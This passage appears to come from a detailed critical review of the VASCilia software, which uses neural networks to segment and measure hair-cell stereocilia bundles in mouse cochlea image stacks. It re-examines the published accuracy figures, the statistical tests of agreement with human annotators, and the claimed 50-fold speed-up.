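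Small differences between outlines can lower the IoU considerably for objects this thin. Kassim and colleagues show upright outer hair cell bundles at P5 that extend through only five images. Suppose one person outlines the arm of such a bundle as 20 pixels thick in five images, and another places each edge two pixels (less than a tenth of a micrometre) further out and includes one more image at the bottom. The smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one, so, ignoring the ends of the arm, the IoU is (20 × 5) / (24 × 6), or 0.69.

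An F1 score at a strict cut-off therefore depends partly on exactly where the annotator drew the outlines. A program could place every edge reasonably and still score lower because the annotator placed the edges slightly differently. Judging the software fairly requires knowing how closely two annotators agree.

### Comparing the software with people

Kassim and colleagues had two annotators outline the same 47 bundles in one stack. The average IoU between the two annotators' outlines was 0.70. The software's outlines agreed better with each annotator's, at 0.74 for one and 0.76 for the other.

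The paper's main text gives a score of 0.76 for the first annotator and 0.74 for the second, but a figure caption reverses them. The caption is probably right, because the ten bundles shown with individual scores in the preprint average about 0.75 for the first annotator and 0.78 for the second, and the statistical tests in the published paper also suggest closer agreement with the second. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

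These averages are easier to interpret as shared volume. If two outlines are the same size, an IoU of 0.70 means each shares about 82% of its volume with the other. IoUs of 0.74 and 0.76 correspond to about 85% and 86%. So the annotators agreed better than the paper's phrase "only agreed 70%" suggests, and the software's advantage is modest. The paper also describes scores between 0.7 and 0.8 as looking "near-perfect", which is generous when about a seventh of each outline lies outside the other.

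Kassim and colleagues suggest that the software does well because it averages the styles of the five people who drew its training data. This is plausible. Suppose one annotator tends to put the edge of a bundle at pixel 10 and another at pixel 14. A network trained on both will tend to put it near pixel 12, about two pixels from each annotator's edge, while the annotators' edges are four pixels apart. Any method that puts the edge near the middle would show the same pattern.

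Other explanations would also fit. A hand-drawn outline wobbles slightly from image to image, and a network tends to produce smoother ones. Two wobbly outlines will usually differ from each other more than either does from a smooth one, so a network trained on one person's outlines might have done just as well. Kassim and the biologists also corrected the training outlines, so the network may have learned their shared standard more than an average of five styles. Training one network on each annotator's outlines and comparing the results with the pooled network would help separate these explanations. Kassim and colleagues offer averaging as speculation and report no such test.

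Agreement with human annotators doesn't guarantee that an outline is correct, because averaging cancels the differences between annotators but not the mistakes they share. If they all included a thin strip of the cuticular plate at the base of each bundle, the network would learn to include it too. It would then agree well with all of them but draw every bundle too large.

The 2024 preprint concluded that the software was about as reliable as proofread human annotations, or more reliable. The later versions drop that sentence and add paired t-tests, which compare the scores bundle by bundle. The software agreed with each annotator significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other, so the difference within this stack is unlikely to be due to chance. This is only weak evidence about other stacks, because the 47 bundles share the same tissue, stain and microscope settings, and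 the same two people outlined them all.

The stack also seems to have been unusual. On the typical test stacks, most of the software's outlines had an IoU of around 0.8 or better with the hand-drawn ones, well above the 0.74 and 0.76 here. Either this stack was harder or its hand-drawn outlines were rougher, so two people might agree better on other stacks. The paper calls the two annotators experts, but according to PyPI, undergraduates and Kassim drew the outlines. Two experienced hair cell biologists might set a higher standard.

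Kassim and colleagues do not say whether the network had trained on this stack. If it had, it might have learned from one of the two sets of outlines, which would partly explain its agreement with that annotator. Having several annotators independently outline a few of the ten test stacks would resolve this doubt, and would also show how much people's agreement varies between easy and difficult tissue.

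## The models for focus, rotation, position and row

VASCilia uses five neural networks, one of which outlines bundles. Two others prepare the stack beforehand. ZFT-Net identifies the useless images at either end, and PCPAlignNet finds the angle that makes the rows of cells run horizontally. The position network identifies the region of the cochlea, and the row network sorts the bundles into the inner row and the three outer rows.

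The position and row networks came before the focus and rotation networks. Kassim and colleagues described both in June 2024, with the same test results that they published in 2026, and included them in the first software release with the segmentation network. Version 1.1.0 added ZFT-Net and PCPAlignNet, which replaced manual trimming and rotation. The revised preprint of September 2025 presents all five networks.

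Version 1.3.0 added batch processing. According to the copy of the release notes in Safety CLI's *Napari-vascilia*, users can list many stacks in a file and the plugin analyses them all without further input. In this mode, nobody checks the trimming or the angle before the plugin outlines the bundles, so a mistake in either step can affect every later measurement.

### Choosing the images in focus

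A stack starts above the tissue, where the images are empty, passes through the bundles, and ends deeper, where scattered light and noise obscure the cells. ZFT-Net (Z-Focus Tracker) assigns each image to one of these three zones. The plugin keeps the longest unbroken run of clear images and prompts the user to confirm or change the range, as UCSD Manor Lab's *Trim Cochlea Stacks* explains.

The network is small. It passes images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels through five blocks. Each block applies a set of filters, rescales the results, sets negative values to zero and shrinks the output. Two final layers turn the last block's output into a score for each zone.

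Kassim and colleagues labelled every image in 135 stacks from five-day-old mice and kept ten of the stacks for the test. About half of the images were empty, so they added rotated copies until each zone had 6,710 images. They later added 13 stacks from 21-day-old mice and 22 from another laboratory. (The paper lists 1,111 noisy images and 2,088 clear ones, but noisy images outnumber clear ones by about two to one in the test stacks, so the two numbers are probably swapped.)

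The test stacks contained 485 images, of which 76 were clear. Kassim and colleagues compared ZFT-Net with four standard networks:

| Network | Clear images missed (of 76) | Unusable images classed as clear (of 409) | All errors (of 485) | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFT-Net | 4 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| DenseNet121 | 7 | 22 | 30 | 3 |
| EfficientNet | 16 | 17 | 33 | 3 |
| ResNet10 | 4 | 34 | 38 | 6 |
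| ResNet18 | 11 | 29 | 41 | 9 |

(DenseNet121 and ResNet18 also confused one empty or noisy image with the other kind, which does no harm because the plugin discards both.)

A switch is a place where the predicted zones jump back and forth instead of following one another in order. Switches matter because the plugin keeps only one unbroken run of images. If images 20 to 27 are clear but the network classes image 24 as noisy, the plugin keeps images 20 to 23 and discards the rest, which could cut off the lower half of every bundle. The same mistake at image 27 would remove only one layer, about 0.11 micrometres deep.

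All of ZFT-Net's errors confused neighbouring zones, and most kept an image that should have been removed. This is usually the safer mistake because the segmentation network may find nothing in the extra image, whereas a missing image can remove part of a bundle. The ten stacks have 20 borders between zones, so 17 errors average less than one image per border. People would probably disagree about as much over where an image becomes too noisy to use, and Kassim and colleagues attribute two such errors in one stack to the annotator's judgement.

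The published accuracy of 97.66% slightly overstates ZFT-Net's performance. The network put 468 of the 485 images in the right zone, which is 96.5%. Kassim and colleagues calculated a separate accuracy for each of the three zones and averaged them. If the network classes a clear image as noisy, this counts as an error for the clear and noisy zones but as a correct answer for the empty zone, because the image was not empty. Each mistake therefore lowers the published accuracy by only two thirds as much as it would lower the simple percentage.

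Kassim and colleagues speculate that the small network, ZFT-Net, made the fewest errors because deeper networks lose too much spatial detail when the images are only 256 pixels wide. Their results don't fit this well, because DenseNet121, with 121 layers, made fewer errors than ResNet10, with ten. They also appear to have chosen ZFT-Net using the same ten stacks on which they report its score, which tends to exaggerate the best network's advantage. Still, ZFT-Net made little more than half as many errors as the next-best network, and a user can correct a wrong range in seconds.

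### Turning the stack the right way up

Pieces of the cochlear spiral can lie at any angle under the microscope, but VASCilia's later steps require horizontal rows with the inner hair cells at the bottom. If the stack is upside down, the software will search for the tip of each bundle at the wrong end.

PCPAlignNet classifies a stack's rotation as one of 72 angles, from 0 to 355 degrees in steps of five. Kassim and colleagues chose such coarse steps because rows in the same image may not be parallel and bundles within a row vary, so even a person cannot settle on an exact angle. A correct choice can still be up to 2.5 degrees off, which would shift the measured angle of every bundle in the stack by the same amount.

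The team used 70% of its stacks from 5- and 21-day-old mice for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. These stacks did not cover all 72 angles, so the team rotated every training image to each angle, producing 1,831 images per angle and about 132,000 in total. Rotating a rectangular image leaves empty triangles in the corners, and a network could learn to infer the angle from these triangles instead of the cells. The team therefore cropped each rotated image to the largest area without empty corners.

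To choose the angle for a stack, the plugin calculates 72 scores for each image, one for each possible angle, averages them across the stack and picks the angle with the highest average. UCSD Manor Lab's *Rotate Cochlea Stacks* describes the last step differently, as averaging the predicted angles. Averaging the angles could give the wrong result because they wrap around at 360 degrees, a problem that averaging the scores avoids. If the predicted angle were 355 degrees for half the images and 5 for the other half, the correct angle would be close to 0, but the ordinary average would be 180, which would turn the stack upside down.

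PCPAlignNet is based on DenseNet121, which made no errors in the test. The three alternatives did much worse on average:

| Network | Mean error | Root mean square error | Largest error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| ResNet18 | 10° | 41.33° | 180° | 0° |
| MobileNet | 10° | 41.33° | 180° | 0° |
| ResNet50 | 10.53° | 41.36° | 180° | 0° |

A mean error of 10 degrees suggests that the alternatives were often somewhat wrong, but the median of 0 means they were exactly right at least half the time. Kassim and colleagues do not give the number of test stacks, but it is possible to work out a likely number from the table. The root mean square error squares each error before averaging, so a single error of 180 degrees dominates it. If each alternative made one such error and hardly any others, the number of test items is about:

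180² / 41.33² ≈ 19

The other figures are also consistent with 19 items. If there is one error of 180 degrees, two of 5 and no others, the mean error is 10 degrees and the root mean square error is √((180² + 5² + 5²) / 19), or 41.33 degrees, as in the table. For ResNet50, one error of 180 degrees and four of 5 give 10.53 and 41.36, which also match.

So the test probably had 19 items, presumably stacks, and each alternative turned one of them upside down. This is an inference, because a test of 38 items with twice as many errors of each kind would give the same figures. But if 38 stacks were a tenth of the collection, the team would have needed about 380 in total.

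If the inference is right, DenseNet121 outperformed the alternatives by only one stack and a few one-step errors. They may all have failed on the same unusual stack. Even a perfect score on 19 stacks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. DenseNet121 also matched the human label to within one step every time, which is a little surprising because Kassim and colleagues found the labels so hard to choose. The test may have contained few difficult stacks.

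An upside-down stack is easy to spot. The plugin shows a preview of the middle image with a slider for correcting the angle, so users who check the preview should rarely leave the error uncorrected. In batch processing, they would have to notice it in the saved results.

### Naming the region of the cochlea

To compare bundle heights, researchers need to know where along the cochlea each stack came from. The position network classifies a stack as base, middle or apex. It is a ResNet50 already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs. Kassim and colleagues replaced its final layer with a three-output layer and trained it on 1,896 images from 109 stacks, with roughly equal numbers of stacks from the three regions.

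The network classifies 13 images from the middle of the stack separately, and the most common result becomes the prediction. This reduces the effect of a single odd image, but neighbouring images are so alike that the vote is much less reliable than one based on 13 independent images. According to UCSD Manor Lab's *Region Prediction*, the plugin displays only the name of the chosen region, so users can't tell a narrow vote from a unanimous one.

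The network classified 28 of the 29 test stacks correctly (97%) and labelled one stack from the middle as base. With so few stacks, the true success rate could be from about 82% to 99.9%, and the range would be wider if several stacks came from the same mouse. Even 82% is far better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. Kassim and colleagues suggest that the error occurred because the two regions are adjacent and look similar. The cochlea has no sharp border between them, so some stacks have no clearly correct label.

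Kassim and colleagues then used Grad-CAM to check which parts of the image the network was using. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each pattern detected by the last set of filters affects the score for the correct region, then adds up the maps of where those patterns occur, weighted by their influence. The result is a heat map laid over the original image. In the examples they show, the highlighted areas are mostly on the bundles.

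This is reassuring, because the network could have got the right answer by recognising the background if, for instance, the microscope settings had differed between regions. But a heat map shows only where the useful information is, and this one is coarse. ResNet50's last filters produce a grid of 7 by 7 squares for an image of this size, and each square covers about as much space as a whole bundle. The map therefore can't show whether the network relies on the opening of the V, the spacing of the cells or their brightness. Height is probably not the main clue, since the network receives one flat image at a time and upright bundles extend mostly in depth.

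Because the network relies on bundles, it might mislabel an apical stack from a deaf mouse as middle or basal if a mutation has changed the bundles' shape. A researcher who trusted the label would then compare the mutant's bundles with normal ones from the wrong region. Kassim and colleagues do not report separate results for mutants. Whoever dissected the tissue normally knows which region it came from, so the prediction is most useful for checking for mislabelled files or for labelling old images with missing records. It is also much coarser than the cochleogram from the Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox, which gives each cell its own position along the spiral.

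### Sorting the bundles into rows

The row network assigns each outlined bundle to the inner hair cells (IHC) or to the first, second or third row of outer hair cells (OHC1 to OHC3). The plugin also offers two older methods, k-means and Gaussian mixtures, which use only the cells' positions, as UCSD Manor Lab's *Cell Clustering* explains.

K-means starts with four provisional centres and assigns each cell to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its cells and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A Gaussian mixture describes the cells' positions as four overlapping bell curves and calculates how likely each cell is to belong to each curve. Unlike k-means, it allows some groups to be more spread out than others. Kassim and colleagues fit the curves to the vertical coordinate alone, since each row of a well-aligned stack should lie at its own height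 in the image.

Both methods work well when the rows are straight and well separated, but less well near the apex, where the rows often curve and crowd together. In an invented stack, for example, the three outer rows are 20, 28 and 36 micrometres from the bottom edge in the middle of the image, and all three curve upwards by 8 micrometres at the sides. A first-row cell at the side is then 28 micrometres from the edge, the same distance as a second-row cell in the middle. A method that uses only this distance must put both cells in the same row, so at least one label will be wrong. Adding the horizontal coordinate doesn't solve the problem for k-means, which tends to form compact, round groups and may cut a long row in two.

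The row network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to recognise large patterns, then enlarges the result to label individual pixels, using detail from the earlier layers. Its input is the stack flattened into a single image, which is enough because the 3D outlines already exist and only need to be assigned to rows. The network can use a bundle's appearance as well as its position. Inner bundles are straighter than outer ones and brighter in phalloidin-stained tissue, which Kassim and colleagues suggested could help a network tell them apart. Bundles in the three outer rows look much more alike, so for those the network probably depends on the surrounding cells.

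For training, Kassim and colleagues labelled the rows in the stacks they had used for segmentation. They added copies rotated by 10 and 20 degrees in both directions, and others with everything outside the bundles blacked out. The blacked-out copies should help with stains that don't show the surrounding tissue.

They tested all three methods on the apex only, where they expected the most errors:

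| Apical stacks | Cells | Row network errors | K-means errors | Gaussian mixture errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 not used in training | 1,102 | 11 (1.0%) | 136 (12.3%) | 169 (15.3%) |
| 16 used in training | 722 | 1 (0.1%) | 66 (9.1%) | 88 (12.2%) |

(Kassim and colleagues report the 25 new stacks and the total for all 41. The second line is the difference.)

The network's error rate was about seven times higher on new stacks than on those it had trained on. The two clustering methods also did worse on the new stacks, so these were somewhat harder, but memorisation probably explains most of the gap. The result on new stacks is therefore the one that matters, and it is still very good, with fewer than one wrong label for every two stacks. It is the best-supported result of the four networks, because the test was reasonably large and deliberately difficult, and the result didn't depend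 on one or two stacks.

The clustering methods are weak baselines, though. In one of the stacks that Kassim and colleagues picture, the Gaussian mixture made 28 errors and the network made none. Clustering might have done better if a program had first straightened the rows, as Urata and colleagues did in 2019. Kassim and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a neural network.

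K-means and the Gaussian mixture always divide the cells into four groups, so if noise exposure has destroyed most of one outer row, they may split another row to make four. The U-Net does not have to use every label, but it might still label the second row as the first when the first is missing. It also has no label for the extra outer row that some cochleas have. Users can reassign individual cells by hand, which is practical for one or two errors but tedious if a whole row is mislabeled.

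## Measuring height, brightness and angle, and checking the results against people

Once a bundle has an outline and a row label, VASCilia measures it with geometry and arithmetic rather than another neural network. It offers up to 15 basic measurements, such as volume and surface area, and adds height, brightness and angle, which hearing researchers often need. Kassim and colleagues compared the heights and angles with hand measurements in Fiji, but report no such check for brightness.

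### From outline to height

VASCilia outlines only the whole bundle, so it can't trace the tallest stereocilium from base to tip as a person does and has to find the two ends another way.

VASCilia first flattens the outline into a single image, counting a pixel as part of the bundle if the outline covers it in any layer. The inner hair cells are at the bottom of the image by this stage, so the point of each V faces up. The software takes the highest pixel of the flat outline as the tip. To find the base, it starts at the centroid, the average position of all the pixels in the flat outline, and moves straight down until it leaves the bundle. The last pixel inside is the base.

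The flat picture has no depth, so the software goes back to the 3D outline for that. The tip's depth is that of a layer in which the outline covers the tip pixel. The base gets the depth of the deepest layer that contains any part of the bundle. The height then follows from the same formula as in a hand measurement:

height = √((0.0425 × Δx)² + (0.0425 × Δy)² + (0.1099 × Δz)²)

Here Δx and Δy are in pixels and Δz is in layers. The voxel sizes come from the 2024 preprint by Kassim and colleagues, but the plugin reads each stack's sizes from its image file. If the base is 8 pixels to the side of the tip, 36 pixels below it and 14 layers deeper, the height is 2.20 micrometres.

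The base point's position in the image comes from below the centroid, but its depth may come from the far end of one arm. If that arm reaches two layers deeper than the real base, the height in the example becomes 2.36 micrometres, which is 7% too high.

The 2024 preprint located the base differently, in the first layer that contains part of the bundle. Stacks start above the tissue, so this layer would normally be near the tip. Kassim and colleagues do not explain the change, which may have corrected the software or only the description.

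The software manual, UCSD Manor Lab's *Calculating and Saving length for Bundle Heights*, describes a step that the paper leaves out. Before measuring, the plugin erodes the outline, removing its outermost voxels. This can get rid of a stray voxel that the plugin would otherwise treat as the tip, but it can also slightly reduce the measured height.

### Tilted bundles

A leaning stereocilium looks shorter or longer in a flat picture depending on the viewing angle, a familiar problem in electron microscopy. For example, *Absence of plastin 1 causes abnormal maintenance of hair cell stereocilia* reports foreshortening errors in its height measurements because the viewing angle was unknown and rarely perpendicular to the stereocilia.

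One solution is to photograph the same bundle at known angles. *Mechanotransduction current is essential for stability of the transducing stereocilia* reports tilting the sample until the tallest stereocilia pointed straight along the electron beam, then calculating a stereocilium's real height from its apparent length at a known angle from that position. At 30 degrees, a stereocilium 3 micrometres tall appears 1.5 micrometres long.

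This correction isn't necessary with an image stack, because the stack records depth and the 3D distance between two points doesn't depend on how the bundle leans. Kassim and colleagues illustrate this with outer hair cells from a five-day-old mouse. Three leaning bundles in the first row, which passed through ten layers, measured between 1.65 and 1.75 micrometres. A straighter bundle in the second row passed through five layers and measured 1.71. If each tip was in the top layer, a 2D measurement would have given roughly 1.3 to 1.45 micrometres for the leaning bundles and 1.65 for the straighter one.

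Tilt doesn't affect the formula, but it can still affect the result because the software chooses the tip and base in the flattened picture, where a leaning bundle has a different shape. Comparing four bundles from two different rows can't show how much this matters, because the bundles' real heights may differ. Imaging the same bundles twice, with the tissue at different angles, would be a better test.

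### Moving the points by hand

Kassim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the line between the two points may not follow the tallest stereocilium. They correct the points mainly when a bundle lacks the usual V shape. The published steps also don't cover a V whose arms are so thin and far apart that its centroid falls between them, where there is no bundle to trace.

Users can drag the red tip point or the green base point in the 3D viewer, and the plugin redraws the line and recalculates the height. UCSD Manor Lab warns that users must then save the heights again, or the results file will keep the old values.

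A straight line between two points underestimates the length of a curved stereocilium, even if the points are placed perfectly. In *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function*, Jeng, Carlton and colleagues (2022) instead used Fiji's segmented line tool, which can follow a bend. The observers who checked VASCilia placed only two points per bundle, so their measurements share its error, and comparing the two cannot expose it.

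### Eighteen bundles, measured three times

Kassim and colleagues' main check of height used 18 bundles from four datasets. Two datasets came from normal mice and two from *Eps8* knockout mice injected with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene. Two observers independently measured each bundle in Fiji. The average height was 3.137 micrometres with VASCilia, 3.027 for observer 1 and 3.010 for observer 2.

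Kassim and colleagues found strong correlations between all three sets of measurements and no statistically significant differences between their averages. They concluded that the software performs about as well as human experts. Neither test is a good way to show this, though it may be true.

A paired t-test tests only the average difference. Software that measured half the bundles a micrometre too long and the other half a micrometre too short would show no significant difference. In a small sample, even a real average difference may not reach significance. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between VASCilia and observer 1 runs from about −0.01 to +0.23 micrometres, so the software's measurements might average almost a quarter of a micrometre longer than observer 1's.

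Correlation shows whether tall bundles get high values and short bundles get low ones. A constant error doesn't affect it, so software that added a micrometre to every height could still have a perfect correlation of 1. Correlation also tends to be higher when the bundles vary more in height, and the ones measured here ranged from about 1.7 to 4.5 micrometres.

*Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography* calls both tests inappropriate for this purpose. Earlier studies of prostate volume had reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.95, but the paper found that the two kinds of ultrasound did not agree.

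A better method is to calculate the difference for each bundle and see how widely the differences spread. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* gives the usual formula:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of differences should fall between these limits, provided that they roughly follow a bell curve and don't grow or shrink with the height of the bundle. Kassim and colleagues published all 54 measurements, so the limits are easy to calculate. For VASCilia and observer 1, they are 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.38 to +0.60 micrometres. The table shows the result for each pair:

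| Comparison | Correlation | p-value of t-test | Average difference (µm) | Limits of agreement (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASCilia minus observer 1 | 0.942 | 0.078 | +0.11 | −0.38 to +0.60 |
| VASCilia minus observer 2 | 0.802 | 0.249 | +0.13 | −0.76 to +1.01 |
| Observer 1 minus observer 2 | 0.830 | 0.860 | +0.02 | −0.75 to +0.79 |

The t-test is misleading about which pair agrees best. Comparing the two observers gives by far the highest p-value because their disagreements cancel out, but their measurements of individual bundles scatter more than those of VASCilia and observer 1. On one bundle, observer 1 measured 3.62 micrometres and observer 2 measured 2.94.

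Both comparisons that include observer 2 have wide limits, which suggests that observer 2 was the least consistent of the three. VASCilia agreed more closely with observer 1 than observer 2 did. This supports the claim that it is about as reliable as a human, at least on these bundles. But matching a human is a modest standard here, because a difference of 0.6 micrometres is a fifth of the height of a typical bundle in the sample. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* points out that the formula doesn't determine how much disagreement is acceptable, so researchers should decide this beforehand, which Kassim and colleagues did not do.

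With only 18 bundles, each limit of agreement for VASCilia and observer 1 is uncertain by about 0.2 micrometres. The software's heights also may not be purely automatic, because Kassim and colleagues moved points by hand in ambiguous cases and don't say whether these included any of the 18 bundles.

### Errors that run through a whole dataset

The errors also follow a pattern. Compared with observer 1, VASCilia gave a greater height for all eight bundles in datasets 1 and 2, but a smaller one for five of the six in dataset 3:

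| Dataset | Bundles | VASCilia higher than observer 1 | Average difference (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +0.18 |

Some of this may come from observer 1. VASCilia measured four of the six bundles in dataset 3 as taller than observer 2 did. But in dataset 2, it measured every bundle as taller than both observers did.

An error shared by a whole stack is more serious than a random one because averaging many bundles does not reduce it. With 50 bundles, a random error of 0.25 micrometres per bundle falls to about 0.04 for the average. Kassim and colleagues do not say which datasets came from which mice. If dataset 2 came from normal mice and dataset 3 from treated knockouts, the software would overstate the difference between them by about 0.4 micrometres. Measuring more bundles per stack would not help, but measuring more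 stacks and animals would.

The heights in the 2024 preprint are another example of how averages can hide errors. Kassim and colleagues used the same 18 bundles and the same human measurements, but their software's average height was 3.119 micrometres. In the revised preprint of September 2025, they reported 3.137, the average that was later published. Although the average barely changed, the individual heights changed by 0.18 micrometres on average and by as much as 0.40. The correlation with observer 2 rose from 0.721 to 0.802. The team already had the observers' measurements when it revised the heights, so these bundles were no longer a completely fresh test.

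Comparing VASCilia with Fiji can't reveal errors in the images themselves, because a light microscope blurs the ends of each stereocilium and people and software both measure the same blurred images. *Loss of Baiap2l2 destabilizes the transducing stereocilia of cochlear hair cells* reports an error of about 15% for length and 40% for width in its own light-microscope measurements. The error may differ for Kassim and colleagues' microscope and method, but 15% of a 3-micrometre bundle would be 0.45 micrometres, almost as much as the disagreement between VASCilia and observer 1.

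### Bundles from mutant mice

Kassim and colleagues later added 15 bundles from untreated *Eps8* knockouts and 15 from mice without working *Cdh23*. The *Eps8* bundles came from six stacks, two from each region of the cochlea. They are a useful test because they are short, so a small error can be a large fraction of their height. The team chose the *Cdh23* bundles because they were severely disrupted, which makes it hard even for a person to decide where to place the points.

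The averages from VASCilia and Fiji were again similar. The paired t-test gave p-values of 0.609 for *Eps8* and 0.851 for *Cdh23*, and a second test, which ranks the differences by size, gave 0.720 and 0.639. These results make a large average error unlikely in either group but, as before, they don't show how far apart the two measurements of a single bundle were. The *Cdh23* check also shows that the method doesn't depend entirely on a neat V.

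### Is it 50 times faster?

The claim that VASCilia is 50 times faster comes from a calculation about height. According to Kassim and colleagues, a person needs 5.5 minutes on average to measure one bundle in Fiji. Ten stacks with 50 bundles each would therefore take:

10 × 50 × 5.5 = 2,750 minutes, or about 46 hours

With VASCilia, they allow one second per stack to calculate all the heights and up to five minutes to correct the points, or about 50 minutes for ten stacks. The ratio is 55, which they round down.

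Nearly all of those 50 minutes are for corrections. Without them, the ten stacks would take ten seconds, so the speed-up depends on how many bundles need correcting. In the 2024 preprint, Kassim and colleagues stated that the five minutes per stack were for correcting fewer than ten bundles, or at least 30 seconds per bundle. The published paper omits this detail. If all 50 bundles in each stack needed correction, the ten stacks would take at least 250 minutes, and VASCilia would be at most 11 times faster.

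The calculation does not include segmentation. Users also have to open each stack, check how the plugin trimmed and rotated it, wait for the outlines and delete any bad ones. Kassim and colleagues do not report how long this takes. If it added ten minutes per stack, the total would be 150 minutes and the speed-up about 18-fold. But much of that time could be waiting, especially in batch processing, so a person's working time might still fall by a factor of close to 50.

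The comparison also assumes that someone would otherwise measure all 500 bundles by hand, but in practice researchers measure only a small sample. Most laboratories are therefore more likely to measure many more bundles in the same time than to save a week's work.

UC San Diego said in a press release that VASCilia speeds up "the imaging process" 50-fold. This is wrong, because preparing the tissue and scanning it with the microscope take as long as before. Kassim, quoted in the same release, correctly refers to analysing the length of the cells. The trade magazine Hearing Review repeated the university's wording in *AI Tool Automates 3D Analysis of Cochlear Stereocilia*.

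### Adding up the brightness

Brightness can show how much of a stained protein a bundle contains. VASCilia lays the bundle's 3D outline over the image and adds up the brightness of every voxel inside it to get the total, then divides by the number of voxels to get the mean. A long bundle and a short one with equally dense staining have the same mean but different totals. Users can measure any colour channel, so they can outline the bundles with phalloidin and measure a second protein inside them.

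The plugin expands each outline slightly before adding up the signal, according to UCSD Manor Lab's *Signal Computation*. This captures signal that the outline missed at the edges, but it may also pick up signal from a neighbour where bundles touch. The plugin can also subtract the background, which it estimates from all the voxels outside the bundles. With phalloidin, these voxels include brightly stained junctions between cells, so the estimate may be too high.

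The total also depends on how many layers the outline covers. A faint bundle may lose its lower layers because the network no longer recognises it there, and a leaning bundle may pass through more layers than a straight one. Kassim and colleagues therefore offer three ways of adding up the layers:

- Mode 1 adds up all the layers in the outline. It uses all the measured signal, but favours bundles with deeper outlines.
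- Mode 2 uses only the top layers, up to the depth of the shallowest bundle. This removes the advantage of a deeper outline, but a single shallow bundle causes the software to discard signal from all the others.
- Mode 3 extends every shallower bundle to the depth of the deepest one by repeating the brightness of its weakest layer. It compensates for lost layers without discarding any signal, but it adds signal that nobody measured.

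In an invented example, bundle A covers six layers with brightness values of 10, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3, and bundle B covers three layers with values of 12, 10 and 8:

| Mode | Bundle A | Bundle B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: all layers | 38 | 30 |
| 2: top three layers | 26 | 30 |
| 3: extended to six layers | 38 | 54 |

Bundle A is brighter in mode 1, but bundle B is brighter in the other two. If the network missed B's lower layers, mode 1 underestimates B. If B really ends after three layers, mode 1 is right and mode 3 almost doubles its signal. The best mode depends on why the bundle appears shallow, which the brightness values alone cannot show.

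Kassim and colleagues argue that differences in depth tend to average out over many cells. This is reasonable if the differences are random. But a mutation that makes bundles shorter or fainter can also make their outlines shallower, and averaging won't remove that bias.

Kassim and her colleagues used mode 2 to compare phalloidin in normal and *Eps8* knockout mice, and set the number of layers separately for each dataset. Bundles from the same dataset are therefore comparable, but bundles from different datasets may not be. If the shallowest bundle has eight layers in one dataset and four in another, bundles in the first contribute twice as many layers. Using the same number of layers for every dataset would have avoided this.

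In a comparison of four bundles of equal depth from one example stack, inner hair cell bundles were still brighter than outer ones. This is plausible because inner hair cells have thicker stereocilia, but it doesn't show how accurate the brightness values are. A comparison with hand-drawn outlines would help.

### Measuring the angle

To find a bundle's direction, VASCilia looks for the ends of the two arms of the V. In the simpler method, "Height only", it takes the lowest pixel on each side of the centroid in the flattened outline. It then draws a line between the two points and calculates the slope:

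angle of the line = arctan2(Δy, Δx)

The function arctan2 converts the vertical and horizontal distances between the points into an angle. In a well-aligned bundle, the line between the points is horizontal, which would give 0 degrees, but the published angles are close to 90. The plugin presumably adds 90 degrees to show which way the bundle points.

This works well for a clear V but less well for the irregular bundles near the apex, where the lowest pixel may not be at the end of an arm. Suppose the arms end at the same height, 40 pixels to either side of the centre, but the right arm has a bulge 20 pixels from the centre that reaches 8 pixels lower. The software will pick the bulge, and the line will slope by almost 8 degrees even though the bundle is straight. The second method, "Height and Distance", also considers how far each point is from the peak of the bundle, so it is more likely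 to pick the end of the arm. UCSD Manor Lab's *Orientation Computation* recommends the simpler method for the base and middle of the cochlea and the second for the apex.

Kassim and colleagues compared the results with angles measured in Fiji, first on a stack with clear V shapes and then on one with irregular bundles:

| Stack | Fiji mean | VASCilia mean | Fiji standard deviation | VASCilia standard deviation | p-value of t-test |
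|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear V shapes | 94.04° | 93.36° | 8.83° | 8.44° | 0.083 |
| Irregular bundles | 87.94° | 86.88° | 7.80° | 5.90° | 0.274 |

The averages differ by only about one degree or less. As with height, this doesn't show how well the angles of individual bundles agree, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If each stack contained 40 to 50 bundles, most of the software's angles would be within about 5 degrees of the Fiji angles in the first stack and within about 12 or 13 degrees in the second. The irregular stack has the higher p-value because its differences are more scattered, so the higher value doesn't indicate better agreement.

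Among the irregular bundles, the angles from VASCilia also varied less than those measured by hand in Fiji. Either the hand measurements were less consistent, or the software missed some real differences. This matters for studies of planar cell polarity, because a mutation can make the angles more variable without changing their average. A second observer would have helped distinguish the explanations, but Kassim and colleagues report only one set of Fiji angles.

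They also tested the software on images from a different microscope, showing young mice with a mutation in *Pcdh15*, a tip-link gene, whose bundles have disturbed polarity. The averages were again similar, with p-values of 0.783 for the t-test and 0.965 for the ranking test. This suggests that the method also works on moderately misaligned bundles.

Going by the published description, VASCilia would report an angle of about 90 degrees for a bundle that points backwards, the same as for a correctly aligned one. The angle should be 270, but the software always draws its line from a left point to a right point, so after the quarter turn the angle can only be between 0 and 180. A reversed bundle's arms point up, so the lowest pixels on either side of the centroid are near the point of the V, and the line between them is still roughly horizontal. Kassim and colleagues don't say whether the *Pcdh15*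 images included any reversed bundles.

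## What it measured in deaf mice, and how the claims changed before publication

Most of the biology in the paper by Kassim and colleagues comes from two strains of deaf mice. One lacks the gene *Eps8* and has bundles that are too short, and the other has no working copy of *Cdh23* and has disorganised bundles. Researchers had described both defects years before VASCilia existed, so these mice are a good test of whether the software can detect a known defect.

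### What EPS8 and cadherin-23 do

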